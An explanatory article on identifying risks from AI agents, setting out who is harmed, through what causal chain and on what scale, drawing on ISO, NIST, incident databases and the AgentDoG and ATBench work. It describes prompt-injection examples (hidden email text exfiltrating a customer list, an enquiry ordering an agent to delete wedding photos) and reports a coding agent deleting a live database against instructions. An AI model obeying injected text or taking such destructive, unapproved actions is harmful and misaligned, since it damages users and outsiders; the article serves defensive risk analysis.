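# Structured risk identification for AI agents: who is harmed, how, and on what scale

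## Risk identification and AI agents: the basic terms

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which people look for the ways a system could cause harm and write them down. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside itself, for example by editing files, sending messages or making payments. Lists of what might go wrong with agents often consist of category names such as "data breach", which are of little use to the people who must judge or prevent the harm. A risk statement is more detailed, naming who would be harmed, through what chain of events, and on what scale. Most of the vocabulary for writing one comes from product safety and general risk management, and some of it must be adapted for agents.

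### Harm, hazard, failure mode and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That definition suits a helmet or a power tool better than an AI agent, which could email a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address without damaging anyone's health or property. For AI systems, harm must also include losses of money, privacy, reputation and rights, so here it means a loss or injury to people, organisations, society or the environment.

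A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Take an agent that maintains the code of an online shop and holds permission to delete files on the live system. The permission is the hazard, and it may last for years without hurting anybody. Harm needs an event: one day the agent clears out old files, passes the wrong folder to its delete tool, and the shop goes down with the day's orders. (Some frameworks for agents use "hazard" for the resulting impact, in this case the outage. "Impact category" is a safer name for that.)

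Passing the wrong folder is an example of a failure mode, a way in which the agent or the system around it goes wrong. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, places the failure mode between the risk source that starts the chain and the real-world harm that ends it. It separates failures of behaviour, such as using a tool unsafely or taking steps in the wrong order, from cases in which the agent's text causes harm without any tool call, such as misleading advice. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), lists fourteen failure modes, and the shop's accident would fall under "Incorrect Tool Parameters".

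ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They trace the probability to three things: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the shop, these are how often the agent does clean-up work with permission to delete files, how often it then names the wrong folder, and whether engineers can restore the files from a backup within minutes. The shop can intervene at any of the three. Probability and severity need not be combined by multiplication, because risks with the same product can differ in ways that matter. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $10,000 have the same product, but a small company might survive the $10,000 loss and not the $1 million one.

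Severity does not specify how many people are harmed. The *Risk Lexicon* from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) accounts for this number by basing the level of a hazard on both how severe the harm is and how far it could extend. Scale is the overall size of a harm, which includes its breadth (how many people, organisations or systems it affects), intensity (how badly it affects each of them), duration and reversibility.

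Managers work with a wider definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. The standard addresses risks that organisations face, so a company that lists threats to its own objectives can overlook harm to outsiders that does not affect the company. A careful user of the standard will find such harm, because ISO counts anyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder and tells organisations to consult stakeholders. The definition alone would not lead them to it. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explicitly lists who or what may be harmed, from individuals, groups and communities to society, the environment and the planet.

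### Where identification stands in risk management

In ISO (2018), risk assessment begins with identification, which means finding, recognising and describing risks. Analysis then determines the nature and level of each risk, taking into account how well existing controls work. Evaluation compares the result with criteria the organisation has set and ends in a decision, which may be to do nothing further. Treatment comes after assessment. The organisation can remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood or consequences, share it through insurance, give up the activity, or knowingly keep the risk.

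The later stages can only address risks that have already been identified. In practice the process repeats, because treatment can introduce new risks, as ISO warns. For example, a company that adds a second agent to check its first must then assess both. ISO also tells organisations to identify risks whether or not the sources are under their control. This is demanding when an agent reads the open web, because any page could be a source of risk.

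NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map establishes the context and identifies risks, and Measure and Manage build on the results of Map. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system. ISO 31000 leaves the magnitude of consequences to risk analysis, whereas NIST has users document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact during Map. A risk statement that includes scale therefore follows NIST. The figure will be rough at that stage and analysis may well overturn it, but without one a reader of the list cannot tell which risks to analyse first.

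ISO confirmed the 2018 standard in 2023 but has since marked it for revision, and NIST is revising its framework too. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House instructed NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction affects which harms the framework mentions but doesn't change the place of risk identification in it.

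### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parts of an agent, starting with those it shares with simpler applications. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the request and works out the steps. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier sessions or outside sources. Tools connect the agent to other systems, so it can write to a database, control a device or carry out a transaction. Developers usually also log what the agent did and add controls, such as access limits and points at which a person must approve an action.

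A chatbot may well have a model, instructions and memory. Tools make the difference to risk, because without them most harm occurs only if a person reads the text and acts on it.

An agent's action-space is everything it can do, as limited by its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides how to reach its goal without human approval. The two can vary separately, as IMDA illustrates with two configurations of a software engineering agent. In the first, the agent may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot write to files or reach external systems. In the second, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. The first configuration gives the agent more autonomy but a smaller action-space than the second.

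These agents can do different damage. The read-only agent cannot break the live system, however badly it reasons, but it could copy a password from a configuration file into its diagnosis. The agent that waits for approval could break the system if an engineer approved a harmful action, so the risk depends heavily on how carefully the engineer reads the fortieth request of the day. Roughly, an agent's action-space determines which harms are possible, and its autonomy affects how likely an error is to go through. IMDA therefore lists action-space under impact and autonomy under likelihood. Nobody can write a short list of the actions open to an agent whose main tool is a whole computer with a browser, because it can do nearly anything a person could do at the keyboard.

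### The CSET AI Harm Framework

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out an early structured definition of AI harm. It draws on a year's work annotating about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news reports. The definition requires four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, a direct link from the harm to the behaviour of an AI system, and the AI system itself.

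The entity can be a person, a place or a thing, including companies, infrastructure and the natural environment. When CSET applied the framework to the database, it required tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, to fall on a specific entity that someone could potentially identify. For intangible harm, such as discrimination, it was enough to characterise the group. Annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more about intangible cases. In one of these, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so failed to broadcast the match. Reasonable people differ on whether the fans or the referee suffered harm.

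An event is harm that definitely occurred, and an issue is harm that reasonably could have. If a self-driving car fails to detect a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, Hoffmann and Frase class it as a near-miss, which is one kind of issue. If the crossing is empty, the failure is still an issue because the car still has the fault. A list of risks drawn up in advance consists almost entirely of issues.

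A harm is directly linked to an AI system if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The train's AI played no part, so the crash is not directly linked to it. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 is directly linked to the car's AI, because its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late. The AI need not be the sole cause. The link therefore seems to hold even when an engineer approves an agent's mistaken deletion, since the engineer would have had nothing to approve without the agent's proposal.

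Hoffmann and Frase deliberately did not define how the AI must be involved, and they left severity and spread for future work. Their definition therefore establishes that someone was harmed and that an AI system contributed, but not how the harm came about or how severe or widespread it was. Hoffmann (2025) later examined how such harms come about in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, arguing that poor understanding of this may be holding back prevention.

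### The risk statement

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which introduces the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, includes sample entries that each give a short description of a risk and scores out of five for impact and likelihood. For an agent that searches the web, "Regurgitating personally identifiable information" scores 2 for impact and 3 for likelihood. The reason given for the low impact score is that anyone could have found the same information on the public internet. That reasoning is reasonable when applied to the company's liability, but weaker when applied to a person whose address, workplace and daily routine were on separate pages until an agent put them together, and the entry does not account for that person.

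"Data breach" hides more. IMDA's entry under that name covers both an attacker who exploits the agent and an agent that discloses data because it fails to recognise them as sensitive. Suppose a company gives an assistant agent access to its mail and shared files. The single entry then becomes at least two statements (the numbers are invented):

- Some 40,000 customers, none of whom chose to deal with the assistant, face fraud attempts for years after an attacker emails the company a message with hidden instructions and the assistant, while sorting the inbox, follows them and sends the customer list to an outside address. Nobody can recall the data.
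- One employee suffers a serious and lasting loss of privacy at work after a manager asks for a summary of the team's workload and the assistant, which does not treat a sick note as confidential, puts the diagnosis into a memo to twelve colleagues.

The attack on the customer list is a prompt injection, in which text in an agent's input makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. A rule that the assistant may send mail only to addresses inside the company would prevent it from emailing the list to an outsider. The rule would not protect the employee, whose diagnosis never left the company. Denying the assistant access to sick notes would protect the employee but not the customer list. Some measures, such as limiting which files the assistant can open, help with both. But a team with only "data breach" on its list could adopt the mail rule and mark the entry as done, even though the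 rule would not prevent the memo.

Risk also includes likelihood, which is recorded beside the three-part risk statement, not within it, in the risk register, the maintained list of a system's risk statements and their safeguards. The statement comes first because estimating likelihood requires a definite chain of events. It is hard to attach a probability to "data breach", but one can at least investigate how often hostile mail reaches the inbox and how often the assistant obeys it.

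None of the frameworks above requires all three parts in one entry. The triple is a composite, and its parts come from different places:

| Framework | Harmed party | Mechanism | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, product safety | Users and others whom the product affects | Hazard and hazardous event | Severity |
| NIST, Map function | Individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society | Contributing factors, with no fixed chain | Magnitude of each impact |
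| Hoffmann and Frase | An entity, always | A direct link, of any kind | Left to future work |
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | No separate field | Risk source and failure mode | Type of harm only |
| *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* | No separate field | Short description | Impact score out of five |

NIST comes closest to asking for both a harmed party and a scale, and *AgentDoG 1.5* has the most detailed account of mechanism for agents. For past incidents, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) already records both whom each harm affected and how it arose. An organisation may want further fields in its register, such as an owner or a review date. These help people run the register but do not change which risk an entry describes.

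## Who is harmed

A risk statement begins with the harmed party, because the severity of a mistake depends on whom it affects. If an agent sends a personnel file to the wrong address, the agent's owner may have to apologize, while the person described in the file may lose a job. People other than the users and the company that runs the agent are easier to overlook, but they seem to bear most of the harm in incidents involving generative AI.

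### A list of harmed parties

Li and colleagues divide harmed parties into those who dealt with the AI system directly and intentionally and those who did not. The first group consists of individual users, organisations that use the system, and its developers and deployers. The second consists of outside individuals, outside organisations, communities and society. A community here is a group of people who share an interest, a culture or a small region, while society is a large or scattered group of people and their institutions.

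For agents, one change to this list is useful. Li and colleagues put developers and deployers together, but the company that builds an agent and the company that connects it to its own accounts are often different, and they have different things to lose. Take a hotel chain whose agent answers guests, changes reservations, books restaurant tables and posts on review sites (the chain and its troubles are invented):

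| Harmed party | How the hotel agent could cause harm |
|---|---|
| User | A guest asks the agent to move a booking by a day. The agent cancels it, and the guest arrives at a full hotel. |
| Deploying organisation | The agent refunds several hundred non-refundable bookings, and the chain loses the money. |
| Developer | The software company that built the agent loses other clients when they hear about the refunds. |
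| Outside individual | A stranger writes to the agent posing as a woman's husband and obtains her room number. She booked by telephone and has never used the agent. |
| Outside organisation | The agent reserves tables at three restaurants for every party and cancels two of them late, so restaurants lose an evening's custom. |
| Community | The agent recommends one large tour operator to everybody, and the independent guides in a small resort lose their work. |
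| Society | Agents at many hotels write flattering reviews of their own hotels, and travellers can no longer rely on reviews. |

The list covers only people and their institutions. For an agent that controls heating or irrigation, it also needs a line for the environment. Editors of the AI Incident Database may also enter a "property interest" as the harmed party, but in a risk statement it is better to name the owner, who bears the loss.

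Some people deal with an AI system without choosing to. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, sorted 962 incidents from the database and found that they needed categories between the user and the bystander. A "participant" meets an AI system only because of some other activity, such as applying for a job. The "public" is harmed in ordinary civic life that nobody can opt out of, such as crossing a border. An applicant who must answer a screening agent's questions interacts with it as much as any user does, but can refuse only by giving up a chance at the job. Such a person still belongs with the non-interacting parties, though the name is awkward, because the test is whether they chose to deal with the system.

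An entry such as "users" can also hide large differences between users. Shelby and colleagues made this point central in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), a review of earlier research. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, summarise its five themes:

- Representational harms reinforce the subordination of a social group.
- Allocative harms withhold opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups.
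- Quality-of-service harms arise when a system fails more often for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harms damage relationships between people or communities.
- Social system harms affect society at large.

Nobody can describe a representational, allocative or quality-of-service harm without saying which group suffers it. If the hotel agent mostly misreads messages from guests with limited English, then those guests are the harmed party. A statement about "users" would invite the chain to test the agent on fluent messages and find nothing wrong. (Some groups are also more susceptible to a given harm, which affects its scale.)

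### Li and colleagues' 499 incidents

To find out who is harmed in practice, Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with another public collection, the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers trained on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two harmed parties, up to two harms and every failure mode that contributed. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

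In most of the incidents, those harmed had not interacted with the AI system. The largest category was harm to autonomy (178 cases), mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's own work or likeness. All but one of these cases affected outside individuals or organisations. All but one of the 106 cases of political and economic harm affected society. Only reputational harm (80 cases) tended to affect the people and companies that had dealt with the system.

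The failure modes also differed by party. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total. Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, contributed to 56, about 11%. For every kind of non-interacting party, the most common contributors were malicious use and what Li and colleagues call undisclosed or unwelcome use (80 incidents), such as students handing in AI-written work as their own. For interacting parties, the most common contributor was hallucination.

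| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most frequent failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

The rows add up to more than 499 because one incident can involve several failures. Given this pattern, testing whether the model gives correct answers mostly protects users. To protect outsiders, a team assessing a system must also examine how users might harm them with a system that works correctly.

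One coding rule probably biased the result towards outsiders. When an incident involved more than two harms, Li and colleagues kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the harmed party. The record of an incident that hurt a user, a company and the public could therefore leave out the user. This may have exaggerated the overall finding, but it is very unlikely to have reversed it, given how lopsided the autonomy and political cases are.

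### Why other studies found different victims

According to Li and colleagues, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez et al., 2024) used language models to classify 639 incident reports involving many kinds of AI, and found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Most of the harm was not malicious. Hutiri and colleagues studied 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 involving speech generators, which produce synthetic voices. In those incidents, by contrast, most of the harm they found fell on people who had not used the generator.

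Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the disagreement to the type of system. A driver-assistance system controls the car its user is sitting in, so a failure is likely to hurt the user. Richards and colleagues found that users were harmed in 76% of the incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system, and 41 of the incidents in this group were Tesla crashes. The user of a cloned voice, by contrast, plays it to somebody else, and a fraudster does so intending to harm the listener. The same split appears within generative AI. Among Li and colleagues' incidents, hallucination was a prominent failure for systems that write text, whereas malicious use was the most common failure for every other type of output.

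Sampling and coding probably also explain part of the gap. Richards and colleagues did not restrict themselves to generative AI either, yet they found harm to users in only 35% of incidents, compared with 39% for the public and 34% for vulnerable individuals. Many incidents were counted in more than one group. One reason for the low user share may be that the "public" category includes victims of scams, which by the time of the study often involved deepfakes.

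The choice of incidents can matter even more. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, coded 9,001 incidents from three databases, and malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of them. When they kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the share fell to 8% under the same coding, because many reports of scams and deepfakes name no company. Somebody would have to recode Velázquez and colleagues' 639 reports by Li and colleagues' rules to learn how much of the disagreement comes from the systems themselves.

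### What the incident records leave out

All of these collections depend largely on news reports, and the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on reports in English. Richards and colleagues point out that journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, so deepfakes of celebrities are likely to be over-represented. Harm to deploying organisations is probably under-represented, because a company that loses money through its own agent has little reason to tell anyone. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users of AI report too little. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings and found that the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of them.

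Both databases that Li and colleagues used also leave out harm that builds up slowly, such as loss of critical thinking or isolation, because they define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues note that such harms may fall largely on users. Users might therefore make up a larger share of those harmed in a fuller record, though nobody knows how much larger.

Agents barely appear in this evidence. Li and colleagues classified systems by whether they produced text, images, audio or video, and had no category for systems that take actions. They counted code as text and found only three incidents involving it.

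More recent data fill only part of the gap. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of these a generative system itself acted, and in 81 of the 336 a real party suffered a consequence. The others were mostly vulnerabilities and demonstrations. Of the 81, 44 were attacks observed in the wild and 34 were failures with no attacker, so a list built only around malicious use would miss a large share of the harm. (Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells security products for agents, and they warn that the counts are not failure rates.)

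The victims in the registry's individual records vary widely. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, which harmed whoever depended on the data. In a research demonstration, an attacker's code ran on the computers of 16 users who had not consented. But the published coding scheme has no field for the harmed party, and it counts each event as one record however many victims there were. Allmendinger and colleagues record who was harmed in each incident but do not separate agents from other AI. Nobody can yet repeat Li and colleagues' comparison for agents, so a team assessing an agent must work from what the agent can reach and ask who could be affected through each tool.

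### Measuring how harm falls across groups

Where incident records do name the harmed party, it is possible to compare how different kinds of harm fall across groups. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose a score for this, which they call AIH. An assessor first ranks the affected groups from 1 to M, giving the highest rank to the group for which harm would be most serious. Then, for one category of harm, the assessor works out the share of cases that falls on each group and draws a curve. After each group in turn, the horizontal position is the share of cases that has fallen on groups up to that rank, and the vertical position is the rank divided by M. The score is the area under the curve ℓ(x):

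AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx

If straight lines join the points, a group with rank k and share f adds a strip of area f × (k − ½) ÷ M. Adding the strips gives a simpler form:

AIH = (average rank of the harmed groups − ½) ÷ M

Suppose an assessor ranks three groups: the deploying company (1), users (2) and the outside public (3). Of twelve financial losses, eight fall on the company, two on users and two on the public. The average rank is (8 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3) ÷ 12 = 1.5, and AIH is (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Of twelve privacy losses, two fall on the company, two on users and eight on the public. Their average rank is 2.5 and AIH is about 0.67, so privacy would get priority.

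A high AIH means that harm falls on groups the assessor ranked highly, whether or not it is concentrated. Vei and colleagues model the score on the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, and describe it as a measure of concentration, which is misleading. In the example, both kinds of loss are equally concentrated, with eight of twelve cases falling on one group, yet one score is double the other. Twelve losses would score 0.5 whether they all fell on users or were spread evenly over the three groups.

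The scores therefore depend on how the groups are ranked. Vei and colleagues applied the method to 816 annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository, using nine groups, with artists and content creators ranked lowest and the general public highest. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. They offer the ranking only as an illustration, and found that small disagreements about whose harm is most serious change the results little, while large ones can change them a lot. After five random swaps of neighbouring groups, the categories of harm kept nearly the same order. Under the rankings that gave the lowest and highest possible scores, political and economic harm scored 0.13 and 0.86.

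The ranks also apply to groups, not events, so an artist's death would count for less than a nuisance to the general public. The table of cases by group and type of harm that Vei and colleagues compile before calculating scores is probably more useful for a risk register. The scores do not show which groups suffered the most cases, but the table does, and in their data these were users and vulnerable groups.

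### Several parties harmed by one action

One action often harms several parties in different ways. In a swatting attack, someone makes a false emergency call so that armed police force their way into a victim's home or close a school. Hutiri and colleagues describe the harms when the caller's voice is synthetic. The police interact with the speech generator and are deceived. The residents never hear the voice, but may suffer injury, damage to their property and lasting distress. The attack also harms other citizens, because it diverts the police from real emergencies.

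Hutiri and colleagues classify affected parties by how they are exposed to the system. A party may be the subject of the system (such as a person whose voice is cloned), interact with it, suffer because of it without any contact, or be excluded from it. They count police who act on a false call as both responsible for harm and affected by it. Similarly, an employee who approves an AI agent's mistaken payment helps cause the loss and may be dismissed for it.

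A risk register should have a separate statement for each party whose harm differs in kind or scale. When the hotel agent reveals a guest's room number, the guest faces physical danger and the chain faces bad publicity. A prompt apology might limit the publicity but would not make the guest safer. The two statements should refer to each other because they describe the same event, and adding their likelihoods would count it twice.

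### Harm with no identifiable victim

Some harms fall on people nobody can name, such as the travellers who lose out when hotel reviews become unreliable. Allmendinger and colleagues provide some evidence that companies often omit such harms when they list their own risks. For each of 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk in its SEC filings, either before the incident or in the next filing. The company had not mentioned it in 41% of cases where the incident harmed individuals or organisations, 53% where it harmed groups, and 78% where it harmed society. The figure was 98% for damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

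Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies include a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain or claim compensation, but the public at large rarely has a claim. The researchers could see only the filings, not the costs, so they cannot rule out that companies simply failed to disclose risks that did threaten them. Filings are written for investors, and an internal register could be much broader. But a team that asks only what might cost the company money is likely to leave similar gaps, even in the entries it does write. The filings mentioned the type of risk involved in 951 incidents, but for 365 of these, the relevant passages named only the company itself as harmed.

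Harm to "society" is often harm to identifiable groups of people. Li and colleagues found 26 incidents of what they call overburdening ecosystems, in which AI-generated material swamps a channel meant for human work. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submissions, which harmed both the editors and the writers who could no longer submit. An agent that can file forms or send enquiries might overwhelm a complaints office in the same way, even though each message would be harmless on its own.

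Where no such group exists, Hoffmann and Frase's rule for intangible harm is a workable minimum, since it only requires a team to characterise those affected. For example, "travellers who rely on reviews to choose a hotel" is specific enough for the team to ask how the harm would reach them. Harm to humanity as a whole needs separate treatment.

### People who bear the risk but gain nothing

People who want the benefits of a technology usually must also accept some of its risks, which gives them a reason to be careful. Li and colleagues argue that generative AI weakens this restraint, because users receive most of the benefits and outsiders most of the harm. They counted harms but did not measure benefits, so their data can support only the claim about harm. Outsiders may also benefit indirectly. If the hotel agent lowers the chain's costs, the woman who booked by telephone may pay less for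 her room.

That is little comfort to her if a stranger is at the door, and the restaurants with empty tables have gained nothing. These parties also cannot protect themselves as a user might, by reading a warning, changing a setting or giving up the product. Their remedies, such as a lawsuit against the developer, come afterwards and are often slow, which leaves developers with little incentive to act earlier.

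Richards and colleagues examined the 48 incidents with recorded responses and found tentative signs that harmed organisations receive more substantial responses than harmed individual users. Microsoft, for example, opened an official investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation, but published only a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016.

Risk statements are therefore more useful when they record whether the harmed party chose to deal with the agent and whether that party benefits from it. A consent form or warning label can protect the hotel's guests while they use the agent, but not the restaurants. To protect the restaurants, the hotel chain would have to limit what the agent may do, for instance by allowing it only one table reservation per party.

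## How the harm comes about

The second part of a risk statement is the harm mechanism, the causal chain that leads from a risk source to the harm. The same person can suffer the same loss through chains that begin in very different ways and call for different safeguards.

### The links of a causal chain

The chain has five links: risk source, failure mode, action, effect on the environment, and harm. In an invented example, a wedding photographer uses an agent to answer enquiries, sort pictures and keep the studio's task list. The agent deletes the folder with the only pictures of the Harpers' wedding before the couple have seen them. The action is a call to the agent's delete tool. The effect on the environment is a missing folder, and the harm is the couple's loss of their pictures.

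An effect is distinct from the harm it may cause, although the two are easily confused. If the photographer had delivered the pictures a week earlier, the folder would still have been missing, but the Harpers would not have been harmed. An action may also not have the expected effect, since a call to delete may fail, or a synchronised archive may repeat the deletion on three other machines.

The first two links are harder to reconstruct because they leave no trace in the archive. Here are two accounts of what might have happened:

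| Link | Starting from a prompt injection | Starting from a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The groom's former partner sends an enquiry with hidden text telling the agent to delete the Harper folder. | The photographer writes "Harper is finished, please clear it", meaning the entry in the task list. The agent takes "it" to mean the folder. |
| Failure mode | The agent obeys a stranger's text as if the photographer had written it. | The agent acts on its guess without asking. |
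| Action | It deletes the folder. | It deletes the folder. |
| Effect | The pictures disappear from the archive. | The pictures disappear from the archive. |
| Harm | The Harpers lose the only pictures of their wedding. | The Harpers lose the only pictures of their wedding. |

A filter for hidden instructions in incoming mail might break the first chain, but it would not flag the photographer's own message. Requiring the agent to ask about ambiguous requests might break the second chain, but it would not prevent the first, because the attacker's text is unambiguous.

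Asking the photographer to approve deletions could help in both cases, though probably not equally. A request to delete the Harper folder would alarm a photographer who had asked for nothing, but one who had just told the agent to clear Harper would expect a request like that and might well click "yes".

The mistake and the injection lead to the same action, so a safeguard that works after the action, such as a backup, can protect against both. The kind of backup needed still depends on the cause. If the agent deleted the folder by mistake, the photographer could restore it from the recycle bin. But an attacker can also tell the agent to empty the bin, so protecting against the injection requires a copy that the agent cannot reach.

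*AgentDoG* includes a similar pair of simulated cases. In one, a job applicant's résumé includes a line telling a recruitment agent that the automated check has succeeded, and the agent schedules an interview. In the other, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list has a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer with that name, and the agent pays the coworker because that seems the most likely choice. Nobody attacked the second agent, and asking the user which Zhang Wei they meant would have prevented the error.

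### AgentDoG's three dimensions

*AgentDoG* classifies an agent's trajectory, meaning the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. Each unsafe trajectory receives one label on each of three dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where does the risk come from? | 8 | Malicious user instruction, indirect prompt injection, corrupted tool feedback, the agent's own failure |
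| Failure mode | How does the agent go wrong? | 14 | Acting without confirmation, flawed planning, choosing a malicious tool, failing to check a tool's output |
| Real-world harm | What is the consequence? | 10 | Privacy, financial, physical, reputational or public-service harm |

The scheme is a response to flat lists, which often put "prompt injection" beside "unauthorised access" even though the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. If a poisoned web page makes an agent open a private file, both labels fit. Two annotators could choose different labels and both be right, which makes counts by category hard to interpret. A flat list also hides combinations, such as an injection that leads to a payment without unauthorised access. Three separate dimensions allow 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, though many make little sense.

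The criticism is sound, but *AgentDoG* itself classifies unauthorised access inconsistently. Its introduction treats it as a real-world harm, and a later passage treats it as a form the risk takes in the agent's behaviour. In a five-link chain, unauthorised access is an effect on the environment, and the harm is whatever the people described in the file then lose. *AgentDoG* has no dimension for effects, which may explain the inconsistency.

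The dimensions also overlap more than the paper's word "orthogonal" implies. The risk source for the agent's own failures covers flawed reasoning, and "Flawed Planning or Reasoning" is also a failure mode. When an agent misreads a message, the two labels are nearly redundant. The Harpers' loss is also awkward to label because the scheme does not require annotators to specify who was harmed. They could label it psychological harm if they are thinking of the couple, or financial harm if they are thinking of the photographer's refund.

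*AgentDoG 1.5* keeps the three dimensions and adds categories for particular agents. For OpenClaw, which keeps information between sessions and works through plug-ins, the additions include contaminated memory and bypassed approvals. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, they include malicious instructions in a software project's files. This approach seems sensible because the added categories suit each agent's tools, while results for different agents remain comparable on each dimension.

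### How well models assign the labels

A company with thousands of trajectories would probably want a model to label them. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, tested whether models can do this, using 1,000 simulated trajectories, of which 497 were unsafe. Their system created each trajectory by choosing a source, a failure mode and a harm, planning a task around them, and simulating the user, the tools and the agent. In many trajectories, a risk introduced early takes effect only several turns later. Five people then reviewed the whole set and corrected at least one of the three labels in about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories (129).

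The table shows the percentage of unsafe trajectories that each model labeled correctly. The row for random guessing follows from the number of categories.

| Model | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.7 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 12.6 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6 | 13.5 | 30.2 |
| AgentDoG (4 billion parameters) | 46.8 | 16.5 | 40.6 |
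| AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion parameters) | 75.2 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the unsafe trajectories as unsafe, so it noticed that something was wrong far more often than it could explain what. It identified 74% of the cases that began with a malicious user, but almost none of those that began with a malicious tool. Models often blamed the user or unreliable information when the attacker had in fact tampered with a tool's description. A risk register built on such labels would direct attention to users and away from the tools. (These are models from early 2026, and later ones may do better.)

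The low scores for failure mode are partly due to the categories, several of which have very similar meanings. When the agent deletes the Harper folder on a guess, for example, an annotator could reasonably choose either flawed reasoning or acting without confirmation. Human annotators agreed with one another on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time.

The AgentDoG models had an advantage, because closely related systems generated their training data and the test. Li, Luo and colleagues gave a small model a similar advantage by training it on 2,000 new trajectories from their own generator. Its accuracy at identifying the risk source rose from 6.6% to 32.2%, almost level with GPT-5.4. Some of the gap between general and specialised models therefore probably comes from familiarity with the labels. But the small model also learned something more general, since it improved from 81.0% to 87.6%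 at separating safe from unsafe trajectories in a different benchmark, built from records of real agent interactions.

Scores also vary with the version of the test. *AgentDoG* reports risk-source scores of 82.0% for its own model and 41.6% for GPT-5.2 on an earlier version with 500 trajectories. On the larger and longer version, the scores were 46.8% and 29.5%. A company can't infer from these scores how accurate the labels would be for its own agent, and a person should check every failure-mode label.

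### Two ways to classify the origin

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) classifies only the start of the chain, dividing risks by whether they originate with the user, the environment or the agent. Risks from the user are harmful requests, often disguised as ordinary business. Risks from the environment arrive in outside material such as emails, files and tool outputs. Risks from the agent arise when it handles an imperfect instruction badly, for example by extending a narrow request to a whole group of accounts, or by sending a message when the user wanted a draft.

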